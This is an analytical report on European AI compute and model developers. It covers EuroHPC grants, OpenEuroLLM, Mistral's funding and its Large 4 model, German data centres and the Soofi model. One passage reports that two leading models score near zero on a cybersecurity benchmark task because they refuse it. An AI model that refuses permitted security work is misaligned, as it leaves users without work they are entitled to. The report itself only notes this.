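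Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC's Large AI Grand Challenge* names the four winners, all of which specialise in language technology. Lingua Custodia is French, Unbabel Portuguese, Tilde Latvian and Textgain Belgian. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, also lists a fifth team, from the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Each had 12 months to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters, then had to either release it under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings, so a winner could keep its model private.

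Tilde used its computing hours to build TildeOpen, an open model that covers 34 languages, including all the EU's official ones. The operators of LUMI report efficiency gains over Meta's Llama 3 of 41% in Latvian, 37% in Lithuanian and 31% in Finnish, and over OpenAI's GPT-4o of 24%, 18% and 11%. The operators don't define efficiency, but in multilingual models it often means how few tokens a text takes up, which affects speed and cost. The gains are a reason to consider TildeOpen for Baltic languages, but they don't show that it answers questions better than GPT-4o.

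In the second competition, the Commission raised the minimum model size from 30 billion to 400 billion parameters and cut the number of winners to one. Splitting EUROPA's prize four ways would have given each team about 2.2 million H100-equivalent hours, less than the Large Scale route already offers in GPU hours. I think a single winner is therefore reasonable if the aim is one large model, though it leaves Europe relying on one team's choices.

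### OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres that develops open models. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chip company AMD, helps lead it, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM*. Its budget is about 860 million koruna (roughly €35 million), mostly from grants, according to Sedlák's Czech report *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*. Its members include France's LightOn and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

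In December 2025 the OpenEuroLLM consortium received more than 10 million GPU hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, the EuroHPC machine in Barcelona. OpenEuroLLM (2025) described itself as the first AI project with strategic access to several EuroHPC centres. The total looks larger than EUROPA's estimated prize, but many of the hours may be on older and slower chips.

The consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026. The model has 9 billion parameters, and the consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 of Leonardo's chips. At typical efficiency, this training would take about 1.2 million GPU hours, or an eighth of the grant. Prelude closely follows the architecture of Qwen 3, a Chinese model from Alibaba, but the consortium trained the parameters itself, so the model meets the from-scratch test in section 1.

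OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that the model is consistently among the strongest of the open models compared on multilingual benchmarks, and that in English it is broadly competitive with other fully open models of similar size. The consortium chose the comparison models, which include Apertus 8B from Switzerland. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the training data, and all other languages make up the remaining 20%.

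Prelude is a research model that predicts the next token. It can't yet hold a conversation, because the team hasn't trained it to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. It is unusually open, since anyone can download the code, the training logs and copies of the model from different stages of training. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) notes that the data for the final phase, about 2 trillion tokens, is still missing, so outsiders can't yet repeat the whole run. The consortium has started on a model with 32 billion parameters, according to its project page.

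EuroLLM is a separate project with a similar name, run by a group of European universities and companies. Its first model had 1.7 billion parameters. In December 2024 it released EuroLLM-9B, trained on about 4 trillion tokens at MareNostrum 5. InfoQ (2024) reported that the team considered EuroLLM-9B one of the best European-made models of its size. A 22-billion-parameter version followed. The University of Edinburgh, one of the partners, says that EuroLLM also won an Extreme Scale grant of 2 million GPU hours on JUPITER, starting in 2026, to add speech, images and video. That is enough to run the whole machine for about three and a half days.

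### Has Mistral used EuroHPC?

Mistral appears to have used Leonardo at least once. In its 2023 paper on Mistral 7B, its first model, the company thanked CINECA, EuroHPC and Leonardo's operators for their resources and help. It also thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, for help with its computing cluster. The paper doesn't break down the computing by provider, so Leonardo might have supplied a large part of the training or only some experiments. It is unclear whether Mistral has trained any later model on a EuroHPC machine.

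### Who would be developing models without EU computing time?

Without EU support, OpenEuroLLM almost certainly wouldn't exist in its present form. EU grants pay for much of the project, and its members depend on EuroHPC for large training runs. When the consortium received its 10 million hours, Magnus Sahlgren of its partner AI Sweden (2025) said, "This is the fuel we need." Members such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn would still exist, since both were building models before the project began.

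EuroLLM is a similar but slightly less certain case. Without the EU's computing, its university groups would probably have continued to study language models, but few universities can afford to train one with 22 billion parameters. They might have obtained time on a national supercomputer instead.

Tilde was an established translation company long before the competition, but the grant probably turned it into a developer of large models. LUMI's operators say the prize made TildeOpen possible. They have an interest in saying so, but the cost supports their claim. Even at €1 per GPU hour, the computing would have cost Tilde €2 million, eight times its cash prize. The other winners also existed beforehand, and the rules required experience with large-scale AI. It is much harder to judge whether they would have trained models of 30 billion parameters anyway.

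Domyn would very likely be developing models without the EU's support, because it has private investors and had already obtained thousands of H100s in Nvidia's cloud. It is less clear whether it would have tried to build an open model of 500 billion parameters from scratch. The prize may be worth only about €18 million, which a well-funded company could raise, but Domyn doesn't disclose its finances. Being chosen by the Commission may also help Domyn get data from governments and attract customers.

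Mistral, too, would almost certainly exist without the EU's computing time. It had raised about €105 million before it released Mistral 7B, and it had commercial computing as well as the Leonardo supercomputer. The EU's computing time has therefore had its clearest effect on developers far from the frontier. EUROPA is the only attempt at a frontier model that the EU is known to have supported with a large grant of computing time, and the company behind it was already building large models.

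## How does France back Mistral and its own computing sites?

France gives Mistral fairly little public money but a great deal of political support. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in the company and lends to it, and the armed forces and other public bodies buy from it. Private investors, mostly foreign, have supplied nearly all its capital. For data centres, the state mainly offers sites, grid connections and help in attracting foreign investors, who pay for the buildings and chips.

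### How Mistral raised €5.7 billion

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta. The company has since sold about €5.7 billion of shares in five main rounds.

| Date | Shares sold | Lead investor | Valuation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (US) | €240 million |
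| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | about $2 billion |
| June 2024 | €468 million | General Catalyst (US) | €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) | €11.7 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | €21.3 billion |

American venture capital funds led the first three rounds. Industrial companies led the last two: ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Samsung, which makes chips and electronics. The 2026 valuation comes from Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026). Mistral says only "more than €21 billion".

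Mistral says its latest funding round is the largest that any European technology company has completed. Mensch said the aim was to train "bigger and faster models" (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*). The company also plans to spend the money on data centres and expanding abroad.

### Who owns Mistral?

Mistral names its investors but doesn't publish their shareholdings. ASML has the largest outside stake on record, having paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company in 2025. If the whole €3 billion raised in 2026 bought new shares, those shares make up 14% of Mistral and diluted ASML's 11% to about 9.5%. ASML also bought shares in the 2026 round, so its stake is probably somewhat higher now. Samsung shared the 14% with many other investors, so it can't have gained anything close to control.

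Mistral's three founders together probably own about a fifth of the company. Bloomberg estimated in September 2025 that each was worth about $1.1 billion, which implies individual stakes of roughly 8% before the latest dilution. Their share of the votes could be higher than their share of the capital.

Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists 23 investors in the September 2026 round. Sorted by where they are based:

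- Nine are American, including Nvidia, BlackRock, Andreessen Horowitz and Salesforce Ventures.
- Five are French: Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Carmignac, Eurazeo and Korelya Capital.
- Five come from elsewhere in Europe, including ASML, the Luxembourg state and the Scaleup Europe Fund.
- One, Samsung, is Asian.
- Three are venture firms with roots in several countries.

This is a count of investors, and the amounts they invested could be distributed differently. In 2025, for example, ASML alone supplied three-quarters of the money. Mistral's capital is clearly international, but nobody outside the company can calculate the French, American or Asian share.

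Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, asks how far the "French champion" still controls its own capital, and counts American, Asian and Gulf investors among its backers. Mistral's list of investors for the 2026 round includes no Gulf state fund, but Gulf money could have reached the company through an earlier round or one of the venture funds.

The European Commission initiated the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish firm EQT manages. The EU therefore probably has an indirect financial interest in Mistral, and it also gives computing time to other developers.

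### Public money and public contracts

The French state has invested in Mistral through Bpifrance, which it owns in almost equal parts with the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution. Bpifrance was among Mistral's first investors in June 2023 and took part in the funding rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The size of its stake isn't public but is almost certainly small. In the 2025 round, all the investors other than ASML together paid €400 million for 3.4% of the company.

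Bpifrance also lends to Mistral. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) from seven banks to buy Nvidia chips (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). Two of the banks are publicly owned, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, which belongs to the postal service. The other five were BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, HSBC, Natixis and Japan's MUFG. If all seven lent equal amounts, the two public banks supplied about €206 million. A public bank's involvement may have reassured the private banks, but they bear most of the risk.

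The French state is also a Mistral customer, most clearly in defence. In January 2026 the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that lets the armed forces and related public bodies, including the atomic energy commission (CEA), use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it doesn't guarantee any particular amount of revenue. France Travail, the national employment agency, became a Mistral partner in February 2025.

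The Caisse des Dépôts became a Mistral customer in August 2026, when it and four other organisations bought computing capacity in advance. It also owns about half of a bank that is both a shareholder in Mistral and a lender to it. Neither the Caisse des Dépôts nor the ministry appears to have published the value of its contract.

### Public research computers

France also pays for supercomputers that researchers use free of charge. Jean Zay, near Paris, is the main national machine for AI. In 2022 an international group of researchers used it to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. A later extension added 1,456 H100 chips for about €40 million. Alice Recoque, the French EuroHPC machine due in 2027, will cost about €550 million over its life, and the EU is paying up to half.

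These machines help Mistral mainly because it can hire people who learned their skills on them. Jean Zay is now too small for Mistral, which trained its newest model, Large 4, on a cluster roughly six times as fast as Jean Zay's H100s at 16-bit arithmetic. Alice Recoque will be much larger, but Mistral would have to share it with scientists from all over Europe.

### Presidential support

President Emmanuel Macron has promoted Mistral more openly than most heads of state promote any company. In February 2025 he told television viewers to download its chatbot instead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. At the AI summit in Paris that month, he announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI, most of it foreign and for data centres. The United Arab Emirates accounted for €30–50 billion of the total.

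France had also defended Mistral's interests in Brussels. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, also campaigned against strict rules. This support had only limited success, since the final law contains binding rules for these models. When Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, a few weeks after the negotiations ended, critics complained all the more because its supporters had presented the company as Europe's alternative to the American companies.

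### What computing does Mistral have?

Mistral began by renting most of its computing and now increasingly runs its own. Its first large site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, in a data centre that the French company Eclairion built next to CEA facilities. The March 2026 loan was for 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips at this site. Laurent says they would bring the site's computing equipment to 44 megawatts (MW).

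Under EuroHPC's conversion, 13,800 GB300s count as about 63,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2.6 times the total for JUPITER, the largest machine EuroHPC has bought, and well above the 40,000 that a Lot 2 gigafactory needs in its first phase. A more cautious figure is 34,500, because a GB300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. By either measure, one private loan is paying for more computing power than JUPITER has.

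It is unclear how many of these chips are running. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, which are from the same Nvidia family. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the cluster used for training as the company's own 10 MW cluster in France. At least 3,800 of the chips were therefore running by the summer of 2026.

Large 4 took about two months to train, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). If the chips ran at 40% efficiency and 16-bit precision, the run used about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The total could be twice as high if Mistral used 8-bit arithmetic. The run needed roughly one and a half to three times the computing that EUROPA might receive from the EU, depending on how one converts between chip types. Pierre Stock,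 Mistral's vice-president of science, called the cluster "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

Mistral's plans are much larger than what it has today:

| Site or target | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | Chips financed in March 2026 |
| All European sites (March 2026 target) | 200 MW | End of 2027 |
| Fouju, south-east of Paris | 96 MW, rising to 200 MW | From early 2028 |
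| All European sites (August 2026 target) | Up to 1,000 MW | 2030 |

The figures for Fouju come from La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Fouju isn't due to open until 2028, so Mistral needs another 156 MW elsewhere to reach its target for the end of 2027. Some of this should come from Sweden, where a site is due to open in 2027 with a €1.2 billion investment that Mistral announced in February 2026.

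### Selling computing before it exists

To pay for the expansion, Mistral sells part of its computing capacity before it is built. Customers buy "European Compute Units", which they can exchange for computing time once the data centres open. They commit for around five years and can't leave early. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Mistral can show these commitments to lenders, while the buyers take the risk that the sites open late.

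The first five buyers are ASML, the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus, the French consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the Caisse des Dépôts. Stanciuc points out that an order from an investor such as ASML is weaker evidence of market demand than an order from an outsider. The Caisse des Dépôts order is also weaker evidence because the Caisse owns a share of Bpifrance.

Microsoft may be Mistral's most important computing customer. Under a deal worth several billion dollars, announced in July 2026, Microsoft will use part of Mistral's European infrastructure to develop its own AI and support its cloud services. The contract includes thousands of additional Nvidia Vera Rubin chips.

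As with the anchor customers at the EU's gigafactories, the effect on Mistral's own training depends on how Microsoft and Mistral split the chips, which they haven't made public. If Microsoft pays for chips that Mistral couldn't otherwise afford, Mistral loses nothing and might be able to use them for its own models when the contract ends.

### The Fouju campus and French electricity

The site at Fouju belongs to a separate project called Campus AI. Bpifrance, Nvidia, Mistral and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, announced it in May 2025 and put the first phase at €8.5 billion. G42, which also backs Domyn, is one of MGX's founding partners. The planned final capacity of 1.4 gigawatts would make Fouju one of the largest data centre sites in Europe.

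Mistral helped to launch the campus, but in practice it will be a tenant. Its first 96 MW are 7% of the planned total, and 200 MW would be 14%. The rest is for other customers, who could include Mistral's American competitors. Investment in the campus will therefore mostly fund data centres in France, and only a small part of it will support a French model developer.

France's main attraction for computing sites is its electricity. Nuclear plants generate about two-thirds of the country's power, which makes it low-carbon, and France exports far more than it imports. In February 2025 the government offered investors 35 sites suitable for data centres. EDF, the state-owned company that runs the nuclear plants, offered some of its own land, which already had grid connections.

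A fast grid connection can be worth more to a data centre than a subsidy, because expensive chips lose value while they sit idle without power. At Fouju, the grid operator RTE, which is publicly owned through EDF and the Caisse des Dépôts, is due to provide 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW by the end of 2029. Campus AI will draw its power from the national grid like any other large customer, so no nuclear plant is reserved for Mistral.

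Two other projects show how much the results depend on foreign companies. Fluidstack, a computing company that moved from Britain to the United States, had planned to spend about $10 billion on a data centre at Bosquel, in northern France. In March 2026, it decided to focus on the United States instead, according to a Bloomberg report that Laurent cites. Fluidstack was also supposed to help equip Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

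Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, plans to open a data centre at Béthune, near Lille, at the end of 2026 and to invest a total of €8 billion there, according to *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026). French developers could rent chips from Nebius, but they would compete with its other customers for them.

### How good is Mistral's newest model?

Large 4 is close to the best Chinese open-weight models at coding but well behind the leading American models overall. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. Mistral released a preview on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October.

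The first row of the table is an index combining nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The other two rows are coding tests.

| Benchmark | Large 4 | Best Chinese model with released weights | A leading American closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 | 26 | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 60.9% (Mythos 5.1) |
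| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.7% | 28% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched this version of the index on 27 October, so its first results didn't include the final Large 4. The score of 26 comes from *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), which ranks the model tenth of the 23 it compares. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from Anthropic, scores 36.

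Mistral raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, from 28% to 41% with three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results. Large 4 narrowly led open models on the test, but it would lose that lead once the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had already scored 67%. Moonshot hadn't released them by 27 October.

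Results conflict on FrontierCode, which tests whether the maintainer of a real software project would accept a model's changes. Mistral puts Large 4 first among open models with 19.7%, just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 19.3%. Artificial Analysis measured an updated version of the DeepSeek model at 28%. The update and different testing software may explain the gap, but Mistral's claim to lead looks doubtful.

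Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but the company's own figures don't support that. On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, Mistral reports 51% for Large 4, 56% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 57% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Large 4 does score highest of any model on one part of the index, which involves reproducing and then repairing a real security flaw. Maier notes that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero there because they refuse the task, so the result partly reflects whether a model will attempt the task, as well as how capable it is.

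Cost is another weakness. Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, according to Nolan. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the model's running cost its biggest flaw. The final version needs fewer tokens, which should reduce the cost gap.

*Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that independent tests of the preview ranked Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China. Mistral meets the section 1 criteria of training its own models from scratch and deciding what to release. Large 4 is much harder to call near the frontier, because it scores less than half as much as the leader on a broad index, and is better described as near the open-weight frontier.

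### Is Mistral a national champion?

Mistral is a national champion by the definition in section 1, and no other French developer gets comparable attention from the government. There is much less evidence that the state controls Mistral or would keep it going at any cost, which the word "champion" can also suggest.

Bpifrance is one minority shareholder among more than twenty, and there is no public sign that the state has special voting rights. Mistral has chosen partners that a government worried about dependence might have avoided, including Microsoft and Samsung. Before releasing Large 4, it let "state authorities" and cybersecurity companies test a version with fewer restrictions. Nothing suggests that these authorities could have blocked the release.

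The French state has a strong power to stop foreign takeovers. Foreign investors need the economy minister's approval to take control of companies in sensitive fields, which include defence work and some AI research. Investors from outside the European Economic Area also need approval to hold more than 25% of the votes in an unlisted company in these fields. Mistral's defence work almost certainly brings it under these rules. The minister can refuse or set conditions, such as keeping research in France.

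This protects Mistral from a foreign buyer but gives the government no say in which models it trains. Foreign investors can still own most of the company between them, as long as each stays below the threshold and they don't act as a group. Mensch said in January 2025 that Mistral wasn't for sale.

Open weights also give France some protection. A new owner could stop publishing models, but it couldn't take back the copies of Large 4 that ministries and companies had already downloaded. The licence lets them modify the model and use it commercially. Only companies that offer it to others as a service need a separate agreement with Mistral.

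Mistral describes itself as a supplier of "sovereign AI" and promises customers control over their data, models and computing. It works in 20 countries and with more than 125 large companies. Stock says that buyers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare mostly ask for continuity, because they fear losing access to closed models. A recent example came in June 2026, when an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks.

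French commentators are more sceptical, though few dismiss the company. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) compares the status Macron gave Mistral to an oversized suit and recalls that critics pointed to the gap between political rhetoric and reality. It also praises the company for now building data centres, finding industrial customers and training a competitive model. La Clé Publique stresses that the most critical component, the chip, still comes from an American supplier, but argues that owning data centres is a real improvement on renting almost everything from foreign cloud companies.

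That dependence on Nvidia threatens Mistral's independence more than its ties to the French state do. If France withdrew, Mistral would lose a small shareholder, one or two of its seven lenders and some contracts, and could probably replace most of them within a year. If the United States stopped Nvidia from selling to it, Mistral could keep using the chips it already has but would struggle to fill the Fouju site with new ones.

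## What is Germany building, and does it have a frontier developer?

Germany is building computing sites, mostly with private money, and uses them mainly for industry and science. It has no frontier developer. Aleph Alpha, which once looked like Germany's counterpart to Mistral, gave up training ever-larger models in 2024 and has agreed to merge into Cohere, a Canadian developer. The federal government pays for a German language model called Soofi, but it is small and meant for companies to adapt.

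### Who makes policy and who pays

Three federal ministries share responsibility for Germany's AI computing and models. The research ministry pays for supercomputers, and the economics ministry funds Soofi. The digital ministry, created in 2025 and led by Karsten Wildberger, is responsible for data centre policy. Each ministry pays from its own budget, so there is no single figure for total spending.

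In their 2025 coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties promised a programme for 100,000 AI chips, which they hope to achieve by hosting an EU gigafactory. That July the cabinet adopted a High-Tech Agenda, with the target of generating a tenth of Germany's economic output with AI by 2030. Germany could meet this target entirely with American models, because it is a target for using AI.

The 16 states have a large role because they run the universities and share the cost of the biggest research computers. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, launched the state's High-Tech Agenda in 2019. It has grown to about €5.5 billion and pays for roughly 1,000 professorships in AI and other fields. Bavaria is also paying for half of Blue Lion, a supercomputer due to open near Munich in 2027. Most of this money goes to researchers, buildings and machines, and none of it supports a Bavarian company comparable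 to Mistral.

| Computing site | State | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich | North Rhine-Westphalia | €500 million | EU (half), federal research ministry (a quarter), the state (a quarter) |
| Blue Lion, Garching | Bavaria | €250 million | Federal research ministry (half), the state (half) |
| Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | Bavaria | About €1 billion, plus nearly €250 million for expansion | Deutsche Telekom |
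| Lübbenau | Brandenburg | €11 billion | Schwarz Group |

The two companies' projects add up to about €12.25 billion, or 16 times the cost of the two public machines. Most of that is for the Schwarz Group's project in Lübbenau, which is still under construction.

### JUPITER

JUPITER is the largest AI machine that German governments have helped to buy. EuroHPC owns it, and the public research centre at Jülich has run it since it opened in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI chip of the H100's generation.

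Germany's half of JUPITER's computing time is equivalent to about 12,000 chips running all year, and most of it goes to scientists who compete for time with research proposals. By the estimate in section 1, repeating Grok 4's training would use that entire share for more than three years, leaving German scientists no time on the machine. So although JUPITER is a very good research computer and can train mid-sized models, it can't serve as Germany's frontier training site.

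### Deutsche Telekom's Munich data centre

Deutsche Telekom built its Industrial AI Cloud with Nvidia in an existing data centre in the Tucherpark business district in central Munich. The roughly €1 billion project opened in February 2026 and was designed for up to 10,000 Nvidia chips. The federal government and its development bank, KfW, together own about 28% of Telekom, but the company runs the site commercially and expects a profit.

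In November 2026, Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member who runs its business-services arm, T-Systems, said, "We are sold out." Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Telekom is now spending nearly €250 million to double the number of high-performance chips and raise the site's power to 20 megawatts. Telekom hasn't given the exact number of chips or a delivery date. Even after the expansion, the site will have less than half the 44 megawatts Mistral has planned at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

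Telekom has an interest in saying that demand is strong, but its decision to spend another €250 million makes the claim more believable. Abolhassan said he could easily fill six or seven more floors. He said customers mostly want the advanced Blackwell chips, and that the site's other class of chip is harder to sell. He thinks money, land and even electricity are available in Germany, and the hard part is finding enough customers to pay back the investment.

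The customers that Bernhard names are mostly industrial:

- Siemens and Daimler Truck are large manufacturers.
- Agile Robots builds robots, and Wandelbots makes software for them.
- Currenta runs industrial parks for chemical companies.
- PhysicsX uses AI to speed up engineering simulations.
- Noxtua sells AI to lawyers.

Daimler Truck, for example, can test new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven days, according to Abolhassan. This testing does not produce a general-purpose model. The site also offers customers 40 existing AI models, and Telekom wants to help mid-sized companies turn them into applications. Soofi is the only general-purpose language model that Telekom has said is training there.

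Telekom is considering a much larger site in Bavaria as an EU gigafactory, but has objected to the terms of the tender.

### The Schwarz Group's data centre

The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, is building a much larger site at Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, on the grounds of a former coal-fired power station. It announced the €11 billion project in November 2025 and plans to finish the first phase by the end of 2027. The site is due to have room for up to 100,000 AI chips and a 200-megawatt grid connection, which is ten times the power of the expanded Munich site and as much as Mistral wants to have across Europe by the end of 2027.

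The 100,000 figure is the number of chips the buildings could hold, and the Schwarz Group hasn't announced an order of that size. Part of the site will also run ordinary cloud services. The group built its cloud, STACKIT, for its own shops before selling it to others. Its technology division, Schwarz Digits, is competing with Telekom and others for gigafactory funding, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026).

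Unlike Telekom, the Schwarz Group is also a major investor in a developer of large models. It was a leading shareholder in Aleph Alpha and now backs Cohere, whose models it wants to build into STACKIT. Lübbenau could therefore become a training site for Cohere, although neither company has announced such a plan.

### Soofi, a small open model for industry

The German AI Association, an industry group, coordinates Soofi, short for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models. The scientific partners are two Fraunhofer institutes (which also take part in EUROPA), the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, TU Darmstadt, the University of Würzburg, the Berlin University of Applied Sciences and the L3S Research Center in Hanover. The other members of the consortium are two start-ups, Ellamind and Merantix Momentum. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) reports that the economics ministry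 has contributed about €20 million.

The project began in late 2025 because German companies were becoming more dependent on American and Chinese models. At the time, no European language model was large enough to be the base for industry-specific versions, according to heise's *Soofi*. The consortium wants companies to use Soofi for technical and regulatory documents, programming and AI agents, and to be able to run it on their own machines.

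The first model, Soofi S, has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion of them for each token. The team trained it from scratch on about 27 trillion tokens, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). The run lasted from 24 March to 13 May 2026 on up to 512 of the Munich site's Nvidia B200 chips, and took 253,000 chip-hours. Ermisch gives a peak of 1,024 chips, but the team's own figure is probably more reliable.

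Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 3.2 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations

That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and about a fortieth of section 4's estimate for Mistral's Large 4. Germany's half of JUPITER could do the same work in about two days. At section 2's illustrative price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, the run would have cost a little over €1 million. Most of the ministry's €20 million must therefore have paid for other things, such as staff, experiments, data and later models.

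#### Design and data

The team copied the architecture of Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from Nvidia, unchanged. A conventional language model stores information about every earlier token and rereads it each time it produces a new one, which makes long documents slow and expensive to process. In Nemotron's design, only 6 of the 52 layers do this. As a result, when each request contains 40,000 tokens, Soofi S produces text eight to nine times as fast per chip as conventional models with 14 to 27 billion parameters.

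Because the team used an existing architecture, it could also measure the effect of its German data. German makes up 7.2% of the training data in the first phase and 15.3% in the second, compared with about 5% for all languages other than English in Nvidia's Nemotron. The sources include a licensed archive of 193 million German newspaper articles. Soofi S beat Nemotron by 4.6 points on the German tests and by 0.6 on the English ones, so the extra German doesn't seem to have made the model worse at English overall.

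#### Results

The table shows average scores for base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. "Fully open" means the developer has also published extensive information about the training data and methods.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Fully open | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 3 billion | Yes | 77.3 | 85.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B (US) | 32 billion | Yes | 75.8 | 74.7 |
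| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | Yes | 71.1 | 79.4 |
| EuroLLM 22B (EU) | 22 billion | Yes | 68.9 | 76.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B (Mistral) | 14 billion | No | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 27 billion | No | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 3 billion | No | 81.3 | 87.6 |

Soofi S outscores the other fully open models in both languages, by a wide margin in German. It also roughly matches small models from Mistral and Google that use several times as many parameters per token. But Alibaba's Qwen model is better in both languages and uses no more parameters per token, so Soofi S's small size doesn't explain the gap. Soofi S is especially weak at competition mathematics in German, where it scores 56% to Qwen's 76.5%.

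The developers reported these results themselves and had to correct them once. After the launch, outside users found that the published training data contained reworded questions from GPQA, a science test on which the team had reported scores. The team had selected data labelled "train" without noticing that GPQA's test questions, its only set, carry that label. Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from all the results and recalculated the averages, and the table above uses the new figures. The mistake was serious, but outsiders could find it only because Soofi's training data was public, unlike that of most of its competitors.

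The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that other critics argued the team had trained Soofi S on far too much text for its size. A well-known rule from Google DeepMind recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, and Soofi S had more than 800. Michael Fromm, one of its technical leads, replied that the old rule doesn't carry over to mixture-of-experts models. A simpler defence is that the rule finds the best model for a fixed amount of training but ignores the cost of running it afterwards. Training a small model for longer makes sense if thousands of companies will run it every day.

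#### Release and larger models

By August 2026, the consortium had put previews of Soofi S online for research and development. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi* gave September as the planned release date, and Ermisch reported on 7 September that the consortium was still preparing the general release. It is unclear whether the general release has happened since.

The consortium originally aimed for a model with around 100 billion parameters, according to L3S, one of the partners. Soofi S has less than a third as many. The Decoder reported that a larger model, Soofi L, was in training in July. But in September, Ermisch wrote that the consortium would work on larger models if the project continued, which suggests that it didn't yet have funding for them.

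Soofi clearly meets section 1's test of training from scratch and appears to control its own releases. But it isn't close to the frontier, and the consortium relies on one ministry's grant and probably couldn't continue training without it.

### What happened to Aleph Alpha?

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple researcher, co-founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, four years before Mistral was founded. The company trained its own general-purpose models, called Luminous, and sold them mainly to companies and public authorities. The state of Baden-Württemberg used Aleph Alpha's technology in an assistant for civil servants.

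In late 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million, with backers including the Schwarz Group, Bosch Ventures, SAP and the American computer company HPE. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that this total included research, business and licensing commitments as well as equity, so although it looks similar to the €385 million Mistral raised a month later, the two figures aren't directly comparable. A company can spend equity on whatever it likes, including chips for a large training run, whereas research commitments are usually tied to a purpose and licensing deals require the company to deliver a product.

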